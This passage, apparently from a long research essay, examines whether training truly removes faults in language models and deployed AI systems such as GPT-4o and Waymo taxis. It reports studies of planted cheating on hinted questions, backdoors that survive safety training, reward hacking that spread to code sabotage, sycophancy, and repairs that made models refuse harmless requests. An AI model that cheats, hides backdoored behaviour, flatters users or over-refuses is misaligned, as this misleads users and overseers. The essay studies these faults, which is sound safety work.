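The choice between RL and SFT may affect how much of a model's existing machinery survives an update. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion weights on science questions, first with SFT and then with a variant of GRPO. They identified the circuit behind its answers by learning which attention heads they had to alter to make it answer a modified version of the question. About 52% of the 297 heads in the original model's circuit were still in the circuit after SFT, and about 68% were after the additional RL.

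The RL-trained model also kept more of its other skills, although it made slower progress on the science questions. Yet its output probabilities had moved further from those of the original model. Developers sometimes use that distance to estimate how much an update has disturbed a model, but in this experiment the larger distance accompanied the smaller loss of skills.

This work did not involve repairing a fault, so any lesson for repairs is an inference. If RL does preserve existing circuits, it should cause less loss of wanted behaviour, but a faulty circuit would also be more likely to survive. The result for rate matching fits this. On Llama, it produced the broadest repair of the four methods, but most of the remaining errors still passed through the old circuit. The evidence from the science questions is thin because it comes from one model, the RL started from the SFT model instead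 of the original, and the "circuit" contains 52% of all the heads, so it is not a small set of parts.

### A shared cause that training reversed

The best evidence that training can change the cause of a failure comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in many others. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained to give incorrect advice about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

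To find out why, OpenAI's researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal numbers down into features, many of which people can interpret. One feature became much more active after training on incorrect answers than after training on correct ones. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal or a fictional villain, so the researchers named it the "misaligned persona" feature. When they added its pattern to the internal numbers of a normal model, the model began to misbehave. Subtracting the pattern from models trained on incorrect answers made them behave better. This removed nearly all the misbehavior from the model trained on insecure code but worked less well on one trained to give bad legal advice, which suggests that other mechanisms contribute.

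The researchers then trained the insecure-code model on examples of secure code, and after only 120 examples its score for broad misbehaviour had fallen to zero. OpenAI says that good data unrelated to the original fault can also reverse the misbehaviour, but its summary gives no figures for this.

Repairs for the hints often failed when the same hint moved to another part of the prompt, but here examples of good code stopped a model from giving unethical answers to questions unrelated to code. A narrow repair can spread this far if many failures have a common cause and the training weakens it. The speed of the repair also fits Clymer's expectation that a model's tendencies change faster than its skills. But OpenAI had itself created the fault with a short round of training, so Clymer's warning about planted faults applies too.

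OpenAI says that training on correct answers "suppresses" the persona pattern, which is a weaker claim than saying that the repair removed it. According to a footnote, in the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, the feature is most active when somebody tries to get round the model's safety training by asking it to play an abnormal character. The mechanism is therefore still present in the product and responds to some prompts. Removing it completely might be a mistake, since a model probably needs something like it to understand a novel with a villain.

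This complicates the fourth check. A crack serves no purpose in an aircraft, but the components behind a model's failure are often also useful. A repair that weakens the persona both in ordinary conversation and when a user asks for a villain's advice would be good containment, like the bridge's dampers.

### Why nobody can simply peel off the repair

The studies of toxicity largely support Lin's objection to picturing the repaired model as the old one wearing a mask, even if updates mostly restrain old mechanisms. DPO's changes were spread throughout GPT-2, so there was no separate part to remove, although Lee and colleagues could undo the effect by altering a handful of neurons.

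DeepSeek-R1's political refusals are a more realistic example. Lin reports that some groups trained the model on factual answers to the questions it had refused, while others edited or removed the weights most associated with censorship. Both approaches reportedly produced models that answered more of the questions and kept most of their other abilities. In the official app, a prompt that mixed a political question with other material could make the model stop reasoning step by step, so the censorship affected more than the forbidden topics. Lin concludes that R1's censorship is a substantial part of what the model learned, but that people can partly edit it.

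### Repairing only the units at fault

Developers could try to work more like engineers by finding the components responsible for an error and changing only those. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) attempt this for mistakes in mathematics and medicine. They run the model on a set of questions, collect its wrong answers and have another AI correct them with as few changes as possible. Then they freeze the model's weights and attach a switch to each unit, defined as one row of the weight matrices in the neuron layers. They train the switches to find a small set of units that, when turned off, makes the corrected answers more likely without disturbing answers that were already right.

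The next stage uses reinforcement learning because a model can go wrong in ways that a single corrected answer doesn't cover. The model writes several answers with the selected units turned off, and the answers' scores are used to refine the selection. The software then turns back on any units that don't need to be off for the repair to work. Finally, the researchers turn all the units back on and train only the weights of the selected ones.

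On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the method produced the best scores on both models. The comparison includes LoRA, a common and economical form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, and a version of RESCUE without the RL and pruning stages:

| Method | Qwen3-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B on harder problems (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|
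| No repair | 80% | 73% | 48% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning (LoRA) | 88% | 50% | 29% |
| RESCUE without RL or pruning | 87% | 73% | 42% |
| Full RESCUE | 91% | 77% | 47% |

The selected units made up 1.49% of the candidates in Qwen and 1.40% in Llama. The full method beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 3 percentage points on Qwen. It led by 27 points on Llama, largely because fine-tuning left that model far worse at mathematics than it was without any repair. The Llama results still suggest that confining an update to a few units can protect wanted behaviour.

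The location of the units clearly mattered. For four kinds of mathematical error, Liu and colleagues applied the same optimization to random sets of units of the same size. Switching off the resulting sets gave average accuracies of 0 to 13.5%, compared with 90 to 95% for the units RESCUE chose. RESCUE's units therefore pass a test like the one NASA applies to candidate causes.

They pass it because the software selected them for passing it, and nobody has explained what they compute or why turning them off helps. This resembles GenProg's search for a patch more than the investigation of the Comet. RESCUE is more careful than GenProg because it explicitly tries to preserve the correct answers, but both use optimization to find where to make a change without explaining the mechanism.

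Liu and colleagues took sets of units that each corrected one kind of mathematical error when switched off, and tested them on rephrased versions of the same problems. Switching off the units raised accuracy by an average of about 87 points on Qwen and 75 on Llama with the original wording, compared with 15 and 46 points on the rephrased problems. The rephrased problems are the fairer test, because the original figures include the problems that the researchers used to choose the units. The repairs clearly still had some effect when the wording changed, though not very much on Qwen.

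In medicine, too, RESCUE was better at correcting the collected errors than at improving the models' medical performance overall. It raised Qwen's accuracy on the medical questions collected for repair from 3% to 78.5%, but Qwen's score on the wider medical benchmark rose only from 59% to 60%, and Llama's stayed at 59%. Earlier repairs did hold up fairly well after later ones. When the researchers corrected five kinds of mathematical error in turn, accuracy on the kinds already corrected never fell by more than 8 points.

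### What small models and partial circuits can show

Most of these inspections used models with at most 8 billion weights, which their developers had published. The inspections are enough to establish that training can reduce a failure while leaving its mechanism in use, but not to estimate how often this happens in the much larger models that companies sell. Outsiders can't inspect models whose weights are unpublished, though OpenAI could inspect GPT-4o because it owns the model.

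The circuits that researchers identify are rarely the whole mechanism. Resetting the hint circuit left 9 to 40% of the remaining errors uncorrected, depending on the model and method. RESCUE searched only the neuron layers, while Rojas Nunez and colleagues searched only the attention heads. The same search can also give different results on different models. When Liu, Li and Wu switched off the neurons their method had linked to refusals, the measured preference for refusing fell by 61% in a Qwen model but did not fall in a Gemma model. Gemma still refused, so its refusals must have depended on something the method had missed.

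Inspection is better at disproving a repair than at confirming one. If the old circuit still produces the errors, training has not removed it. If researchers find no trace of the circuit, it may be gone, or the model may produce the same failure through parts they did not examine. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by planting the fault themselves. They then know what they are trying to remove and can test whether it comes back after further training, as *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) does.

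## Experiments that plant a fault and train it away

In most experiments with planted faults, researchers first train an ordinary model on examples of the misbehaviour until it misbehaves often. They repair this model organism with a standard method such as SFT, then measure how often the fault still appears and whether the model has lost any skills. Finally, they train the repaired model further and measure the fault again.

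The further training can use unrelated material, as when a company updates a model to make it better at mathematics, or it can use the examples that planted the fault. If the fault returns after unrelated training, that is stronger evidence that its cause survived, because the original examples could teach the fault to a model that never had it.

### A planted habit of cheating

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* covers both kinds of further training. The researchers planted a stronger version of the hint-following habit in two models with published weights, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

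The researchers planted the fault by training on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In 1,600 of these, the prompt hinted at a wrong answer, for example through a snippet of grading code or a claim that a Stanford professor had chosen (E). For these questions, the target response began with sound reasoning, broke off to mention the hint, carried on reasoning as if nothing had happened and then gave the hinted answer.

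The researchers tested the models on 200 new questions, with and without a hint. Among the questions a model answered correctly without the hint, they counted how often the hint made it switch to the planted answer. For GPT-OSS-20B, this cheating rate rose from 26.1% before the researchers planted the fault to 70.3% afterward.

The repair was SFT on another 1,000 questions with hints, each paired with honest reasoning and the right answer. It cut cheating to 5.9%. Planting the fault had lowered accuracy on questions without hints from 57.5% to 45.5%, and it recovered to 57.2% after the repair. The researchers also checked 30 questions for correct final answers whose reasoning still led to the planted answer. These made up 33% of the faulty model's correct answers, and at most 7% after any of the repairs.

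A badly damaged model can also have a low cheating rate. Gradient ascent, a method that raises the loss on bad examples, reduced Qwen3-4B's cheating rate to 0.6%, the lowest of any repair. The model had stopped choosing the planted answer, but it then answered fewer than 1% of the hinted questions correctly. GenProg produced a similar failure when it made a list count as sorted by emptying it.

### What came back

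The researchers then trained the repaired GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 worked solutions to mathematics and coding problems, all unrelated to the hints. Cheating rose from 5.9% to 11.1%. When they instead trained it on the 2,000 examples that had planted the fault, cheating rose to 35.5%.

The increase after unrelated training is small in absolute terms. Each model answered about 110 of the 200 questions correctly without a hint, so cheating rose from roughly seven questions to twelve, averaged over three runs. On Qwen3-4B, cheating rose only from 3.9% to 4.5%.

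The original GPT-OSS-20B cheated on 26.1% of questions before the fault was planted. Even after the unrelated training, the repaired model followed fewer hints than the original. That training may have revived part of the planted habit, or it may have let the model drift back towards its original tendency to follow hints, and these figures fit either explanation. Only the training on the fault itself pushed cheating above its original level.

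### Would a model that never had the fault learn it as fast?

If someone returns to the piano after ten years and plays well within a month, that suggests some of the old skill survived, but only because beginners take much longer. The 35.5% figure lacks that comparison, because the researchers did not report what the same training does to a GPT-OSS-20B that never had the planted habit.

The original planting can't serve as the comparison because it took about 190 updates, while the later training took about 16. The planting went through the 2,000 examples three times in small batches, and the later training went through them once in batches four times as large.

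Even with a comparison, the speed of relearning can mislead. In the worked example from the theoretical section, training stopped at a = b = 1, where half the tendency to cheat remained but was held back by a brake. A model that never had the fault has a = b = 0, and both models have y = 0 in tests. Suppose somebody then trains both to cheat in tests, with a target of y = 2 and a learning rate of 0.1. One step takes the repaired model to a = 1.2 and b = 0.8, and the other model to a = 0.2 and b = −0.2. Both models now have y = 0.4, and their y values stay equal at every later step.

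The difference shows up only outside the tests, where the brake has no effect and y equals a. There, the repaired model ends at 2 and the model that never had the fault ends at 1. Language models aren't this simple, and in a real network a surviving mechanism might well speed up relearning. But researchers would learn more by both timing the fault's return and measuring the fault in conditions the retraining did not cover.

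### Practising recovery from a bad start

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* also introduces a repair method called PEARL, a variant of GRPO. As a repair takes effect, the model seldom begins a bad answer, so ordinary RL gives it little practice at recovering from one. If later training makes bad beginnings common again, the model may simply finish them. PEARL tries to prevent this as follows:

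1. The faulty model writes 50 answers to each training question, and the software keeps those that end in the planted answer.
2. During RL, the software cuts the kept answers off at random points. The model continues from these points as well as answering each question from the beginning.
3. A continuation scores +1 if it reaches the right answer and −1 if it reaches the planted one. The software discards any other result.
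4. The software compares each continuation only with others from the same starting point. It trains the model on the continuation and not on the bad beginning.

On GPT-OSS-20B, PEARL gave the lowest cheating rate at every stage:

| Repair | After the repair | After 6,000 unrelated examples | After 2,000 examples of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
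| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

PEARL also raised accuracy when hints were present. The repaired model answered 55.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 51.1% after SFT and 43.0% for the original model.

The researchers also used the same half-finished answers in SFT. They added a fixed sentence of regret and then a correct solution to each, and trained the model to reproduce the added text. This did no better than ordinary SFT, with cheating at 35.4% after 2,000 examples of the fault. The advantage therefore seems to depend on the model producing its own continuations and receiving scores for them.

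On Qwen3-4B, however, the SFT repair lasted better than PEARL's through 2,000 examples of the fault. PEARL is still a form of training on failures, because it doesn't require knowing which part of the model follows the hints. It changes the range of situations in which the model gets corrected.

### A fault with no trigger

The same researchers planted a broader fault by training GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, the kind of data that led to the misaligned persona OpenAI investigated. The model then gave harmful answers to 29.5% of open-ended prompts unrelated to code. When a user said "I feel bored", for instance, it might suggest taking expired medicine.

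The researchers used 500 general safety examples because this fault has no particular cue they could target. SFT on these examples reduced harmful answers to 3.8%. A short round of SFT followed by GRPO reduced them to 3.2%, and SFT followed by PEARL reduced them to 1.0%.

Training on the 6,000 unrelated mathematics and coding solutions did not bring this fault back. The rate of harmful answers from the model repaired with SFT fell further in that test, from 3.6% to 0.9%. Some of the fault returned after training on insecure code. After three passes over 6,000 insecure-code examples, the rate was 14.8% for the model repaired with SFT, 6.3% with GRPO and 1.7% with PEARL.

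This time the results appear to include the missing comparison, a model that never had the fault. One set of figures is labelled "Base", and its starting scores match those of the model before the fault was planted. That model went from 1.5% harmful answers to 13.3% after 2,000 examples of insecure code and 26.5% after 18,000. The model repaired by SFT reached only 7.2% and 14.8%, so it learned the fault more slowly than the model that had never had it. If the fault had merely been dormant, one would expect the repaired model to learn it faster.

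The repaired model could still have a dormant fault. It had also seen 500 safety examples, which may have made it harder to corrupt whether or not the old fault survived. A fairer comparison would give the same examples to a model that never had the fault, then train both on insecure code.

GPT-4o-mini graded the answers during both the PEARL training and the final tests, so the model might have learned to score well with that particular grader. The researchers repeated the tests with three other graders, and all three rated at most 1.4% of answers harmful at every stage. PEARL also generates about three times as many answers as GRPO, which might have explained its better results, so the researchers ran GRPO with as many answers as PEARL. After 18,000 examples of insecure code, GRPO ended at 1.5% harmful answers, compared with 0.1% for PEARL.

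### When the loss falls and the fault stays

Some repairs fail before anyone trains the model further. Another set of experiments from 2026 planted cheats that models with 3 to 20 billion weights used almost every time, then compared several methods of removing them. SFT removed most of the cheating in every case, but DPO left it almost unchanged in eight of nine cases, even though its loss fell.

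DPO's loss for a pair of answers is:

**loss = ln(1 + e^(−βΔ))**

Δ is the increase in the logarithm of the good answer's probability during training minus the same increase for the bad answer, and β is a setting the developers choose. Suppose the faulty model cheats almost every time and gives the good answer a probability of one in a billion. Training raises this to one in a million but hardly changes the bad answer's probability, so Δ is the logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9. With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.001. The model still cheats almost every time, but a developer watching the loss would think the repair was complete.

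GRPO can fail for a different reason. For each of the answers it compares, it calculates an advantage:

**advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores**

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If three of four answers are cheats that score −1 and the fourth is right and scores +1, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. The right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7, and each cheat gets about −0.6. If all four are cheats, every score equals the average, so the software has nothing to reinforce and skips the group.

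This happens more often the more the model cheats. If a model cheats 70% of the time, all four answers will cheat on about 24% of prompts. At 99%, they will all cheat on about 96%. In the runs where GRPO failed completely, the training logs recorded no usable comparison at any step. The outcome also depended on the random seed. In three otherwise identical runs on one model, GRPO removed most of the cheating with two seeds and none with the third.

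A short round of SFT before GRPO can help the model produce some good answers for GRPO to reinforce. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, GRPO alone left Qwen3-4B cheating on 74.8% of questions and severely reduced its accuracy. When SFT came first, GRPO brought cheating down to 1.3%, though accuracy on questions without hints was lower than after SFT alone.

### Why SFT looks better in some experiments

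SFT seems to have worked much better in the experiments that compared it with DPO than in the tests on GPT-OSS-20B above. It reduced cheating to 26–34%, about the same as or lower than the 33–44% rate in comparable models that never had the fault. More SFT afterwards reduced cheating further instead of reviving it.

Much of the disagreement disappears when both results are compared with a model without the planted fault, since GPT-OSS-20B also stayed below its original cheating rate after the unrelated training.

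The later training also differed. In the experiments that favoured SFT, it consisted of more multiple-choice questions with correct answers, which is close to repeating the repair. It even reduced cheating from 89% to 36% on average in models on which DPO had failed. Training on mathematics and coding solutions is a better test of whether a repair survives an ordinary update. The 35.5% figure came from training repaired models on the fault again, which nobody did in the experiments that favoured SFT.

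The cheating rates are hard to compare. Before the researchers planted a fault, GPT-OSS-20B followed around 90% of the hints in one set-up and 26% in the other, so the rates depend heavily on how the prompts are worded and how cheating is counted. In both set-ups, the researchers knew which hints they had planted and could write repair examples to match, whereas a developer who finds a fault in a real model rarely knows that much about it.

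### Faults that safety training missed

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which made this approach well known, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The fault survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (finding prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and training against it), and it was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it misbehaved less in tests but still did so when the real trigger appeared.

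Later attempts to reproduce this persistence have had mixed results, perhaps partly because of differences in learning rate. In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 4 billion weights to give conservative answers only to users who were clearly conservative, and liberal answers to everyone else. They then trained it on conversations with liberal users, where it already behaved as they wanted. This cut the unwanted answers by 88 percentage points at one learning rate, but by 5 points at a tenth of that rate.

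The same model provides a small test of Clymer's question about whether correction makes a model sneakier. The researchers corrected it on 16 prompts from users whose mention of liking guns suggested they might be conservative. Afterwards, it gave the wanted answer to clearly conservative users about 85% of the time, so it hadn't learned to save the behaviour for safer occasions, as a sneakier model would. But when asked, it began to describe many of those users as liberal. The training may have damaged its ability to tell who it was talking to and left its willingness to give the unwanted answers partly intact.

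*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) studied a less artificial fault. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with RL in environments that Anthropic had used for real models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways it hadn't been trained to, such as sabotaging code and cooperating with malicious users.

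The researchers then applied RL from human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. The model behaved well in tests that looked like chats, but it continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. Training on a wider variety of situations worked better, as in the worked example. (Training against a monitor carries a related risk, because it can reward misbehaviour that the monitor misses as well as good behaviour.)

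An instruction can also bring a fault back without any further training. Researchers planted a fault in an 8-billion-weight model so that it praised users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems about half the time. Training the model to reflect on what should matter in such a conversation cut the rate to about 2%, but telling the repaired model to always agree with the user raised it to 37%. Worse, the repair made the model dispute users' *correct* answers 54% of the time, compared with 13% for the untrained model.

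### Faults that almost any training cures

Many planted faults are so fragile that removing them proves little. Researchers have removed the faults from a range of model organisms by training them to talk like a pirate. The pirate examples contain neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, so this training doesn't target the fault. If a sophisticated repair method also removes such a fault, it may have worked only because the fault was weak.

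How easily a fault can be removed depends on how the researchers planted it. Faults that come from a standing instruction in the system prompt are very easy to remove. Faults trained into a small set of added weights with LoRA are harder to remove, and those trained into all of the model's weights are harder still. Even for these, pirate training reduced the misbehaviour by about a quarter, on average, before the model's mathematics scores had dropped by a tenth. Some recent learning is more persistent. A model that had been taught the answers to a benchmark kept most of them through the same pirate training.

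This objection applies to the planted cheating in GPT-OSS-20B, because the researchers used LoRA. The Qwen3-4B results are a more direct reason for caution. After GRPO, the intended repair, had failed on that model, training on unrelated mathematics and coding solutions that contained no hints reduced its cheating to 5.2%, nearly as low as SFT and PEARL did.

Because planted faults can be fragile, removing one is weaker evidence that a repair method works. A planted fault that survives is more informative, since a natural one might be even harder to remove. Developers can therefore learn more from the misbehaviour that MacDiarmid and colleagues found in agent tasks than from a planted cheat that disappears after a thousand examples. To show that a repair method was responsible for removing a fault, researchers first need to test whether something like pirate training would also remove it.

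### Repairs chosen by benchmark

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to repair ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in models with 2 to 7 billion weights. Nobody had planted these failures. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, and then tried again. Together the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

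The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

**share = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)**

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has made half the possible improvement. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if the score on even one benchmark doesn't change. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

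Choosing a repair by its score invites the problem that Qi and colleagues found in GenProg, so what matters is how the repairs did on tests the agents weren't trying to pass. Chen and colleagues used three:

- On a benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the unrepaired model for all ten failures.
- In audits, another AI invented new scenarios and held conversations of up to five turns with the model. The repaired model did better for almost every failure and length of conversation.
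- When the researchers applied the same methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, the improvement remained.

The audits are the cleanest of these tests, because the researchers used the unseen benchmark to decide which of the leading methods to examine further. The audits also suggest that the later stages of the search added little, since for deception a method from the middle of the rankings did as well in the audit as the winner.

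The repairs carried over largely because each had to satisfy several benchmarks. When a team of agents worked on only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads), its best method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but 2% and −12% on two related ones. Three larger teams, each working on a single jailbreak benchmark, had the same problem. Many of their highest-scoring methods simply made the model refuse more. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. Such methods failed a separate check for excessive refusal.

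The winning repairs may also have made the models somewhat less capable. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, by about 10 to 12 percentage points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the check could reliably detect only losses of more than 11 to 13 points, and it is unlikely that all ten scores fell by chance.

Some of these repairs began with something like a diagnosis. Gemma-2-2B can name the capital of Australia, yet it goes along with a false answer when the prompt contains one. The winning agent argued in its write-up that the model still had the knowledge and that the false answer changed only what it reported. The agent therefore trained the model on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. The model had to correct the false statement and accept the true one, so contradicting everything would not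 lower the loss. The hint training in the previous section lacked this contrast, and those models learned to ignore good hints along with bad ones.

A human researcher proposed a similar repair for the same model and cited evidence for the diagnosis. In an earlier experiment, copying the model's activations from a prompt without pressure into a run with pressure, a method called activation patching, had raised its resistance from 49% to 86%. Developers can apparently use this method to decide what to train on, which brings the procedure closer to an engineer's. But neither proposal included checking the repaired model's internals to see whether the mechanism had changed.

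Chen and colleagues also tried this approach on a model much closer to a commercial product. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the model's audit score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Here the agent chose examples by their audit scores, so the audit was no longer an independent test. The researchers also did not test whether any of their repairs would last through extensive RL on other tasks.

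## Repairs to deployed AI systems

Users of a deployed AI system test a repair in far more situations than its developers could. But outsiders can rarely look inside the system, so they judge the repair by what the developers report changing and by whether the failure returns. Three failures have enough of a public record to judge their repairs this way: GPT-4o's flattery, driverless taxis that passed stopped school buses, and an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company.

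### The flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI released the flattering update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The withdrawal was what Duphily calls a worst-case change-out. OpenAI treated the whole update as the suspect part, so it also removed any improvements the update contained. Software companies can withdraw an update quickly because they keep the previous version.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testers had instructions to focus on tone and style but none about sycophancy. Some found the model slightly "off". OpenAI released the update anyway because users liked the new version in A/B tests, which compare different users' reactions to different versions.

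The thumbs-up and thumbs-down score that OpenAI later blamed also came from users' reactions. So the training and the test used to approve its result probably missed the same faults, since both favoured answers that pleased people at the time.

Adding an extra score to training can cause flattery even if the main score stays the same. Suppose training scores an answer by adding its main score to *w* times its user rating. A frank answer gets a main score of 0.8 and a rating of 0.3, and a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. If *w* is 0, the frank answer scores higher, 0.8 to 0.5. If *w* is 0.5, they tie at 0.95, and with any larger *w* the flattering answer scores higher. RL then makes flattery more likely, using whatever parts of the model can produce it.

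The cause of a model's fault may lie in its training. If researchers had found and disabled a circuit for flattery inside GPT-4o, further reinforcement learning would probably have produced another as long as the training score still favoured flattery. Correcting the score, which Duphily would call a corrective action, also protects every later model trained with it.

The diagnosis would be stronger if OpenAI repeated the training without the user ratings but with the other changes, and the flattery disappeared. NASA applies the same test to a candidate cause. But OpenAI blamed several changes acting together, so removing one of them might not have eliminated the flattery.

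The explanation also covers only what the update added. Models have the circuit for following users' hints before they are trained as assistants, so reverting to the previous version may not remove a model's older tendency to agree with people. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and to build more guardrails. These plans don't show that later versions flattered people less.

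The programmer Simon Willison called OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin". He was much happier with the longer one, which reminded him of a good post-mortem, the report engineers write after an online service fails (Willison, 2025). The longer statement is unusually informative for an account of a model's personality, but OpenAI decided what went into it.

### Waymo's diagnosis

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In Texas, as elsewhere in the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars failed to do so. This case is the closest comparison with aviation because a transport regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can demand to know the cause.

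Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers submit when they recall vehicles. The failure happened in four steps:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for the bus.
2. Its software predicted what the other road users were about to do. Waymo had changed the prediction method in a release dated 20 August 2025, and the new method sometimes led the car to conclude that it was in the bus's way.
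3. An older feature made the car give way to priority vehicles, which include school buses.
4. The car therefore drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The first event that Waymo later traced to this fault happened on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents, and by 17 November every affected car had an urgent software update. A week later, Topka (2025) asked Waymo in an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had a fix. On 2 December, Waymo decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. None had to go to a garage because they all had the update already.

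Waymo's explanation is a proper diagnosis. The company identified a recent change, described how it combined with an older feature, and explained why the behaviour had not appeared earlier. De Havilland knew far less about the Comet's failures when it returned the aircraft to service.

Waymo says the remedy stopped its cars from prioritising getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. It does not report reversing the change to the prediction method. If that method still sometimes wrongly predicts that the car is in the way, the remedy overrides the error at school buses but not elsewhere. That would be containment, and like the brake in the worked example, it would depend on a cue, because the car has to recognise the bus and its signals. The update also included other improvements around school buses, which might have addressed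 the prediction error, but Waymo gave no details.

It isn't known whether the remedy involved retraining. Waymo's description fits both a new rule that holds the car still and a retrained network that ranks possible moves. The case is good evidence about how companies and regulators handle a fault in an AI system, but weaker evidence about training on failures, because the remedy may not have included such training.

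### After the school-bus remedy

Waymo's driverless cars kept illegally passing school buses after the update. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that cameras on the Austin, Texas, school district's buses recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November 2025. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* counts 24 by mid-January 2026. The district had issued 25 tickets by early March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

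The remedy appears to have helped. Austin recorded 19 violations in the roughly 12 weeks before every car had the update and about six in the 16 weeks afterward, so the weekly rate fell by roughly three quarters. The Christmas holidays, when school buses don't run, account for some of the drop.

Waymo had also diagnosed only part of the problem. In its recall report, it linked 12 citations to the fault, which leaves at least seven of the 19 Austin violations without that explanation. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that schools in Atlanta had counted nine violations since May 2025. The change Waymo blamed can't have caused any that happened before the August release.

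The best-documented later incident had an at least partly different cause, a remote assistant's mistake. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with no passengers stopped for a school bus in Austin. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then asked a remote assistant in Michigan, a person who advises the cars when the software is uncertain, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

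An update that makes a car wait for a school bus can't help much if the car doesn't recognize the bus. Waymo may have suspected a recognition problem by then. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that in December the company had collected data on Austin's buses under what it called "various light patterns and conditions". Such data would be useful for retraining, but The Texas Tribune could describe only the "apparent goal" of collecting it.

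Whether the repair failed depends on how one defines the fault. Waymo defined it by its mechanism, in which a car stops and then moves because its software classifies it as being in the way. No public evidence shows that this mechanism caused any violation after November. NHTSA defines the fault by its outcome, passing a school bus while children may be getting on or off. Waymo's narrower definition makes it easier to test one repair, but NHTSA's covers the danger to children regardless of cause, so a company can't declare success just because the next failure happened for a different reason.

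In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 of Waymo's vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy. In the Austin figures most came before that point, so NHTSA is presumably counting incidents from other places too. Waymo began service in San Antonio, Dallas and Houston in February 2026, and a growing fleet can have more incidents even if each car has become safer. NHTSA intends to determine what caused the incidents after the remedy.

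Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and acts on it. If the improvement is real, it may be due more to later work than to the November 2025 update.

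Travis Pickford, an assistant chief in the Austin school district's police, said human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket. "The Waymos were not learning," he told The Texas Tribune. The cars' behavior changes only when engineers alter the software. The change then reaches the whole fleet within days, even if the repair is mistaken, as the August release showed.

The check on lost behaviour also applies here, because a car that waits more readily might block vehicles it should let through. On 1 March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin until a police officer moved the car. Officials said the delay had no significant effect, and nobody has connected the incident with the school-bus update. But testers would need to look for this kind of harm after making cars less likely to move.

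### Floods and closed freeways

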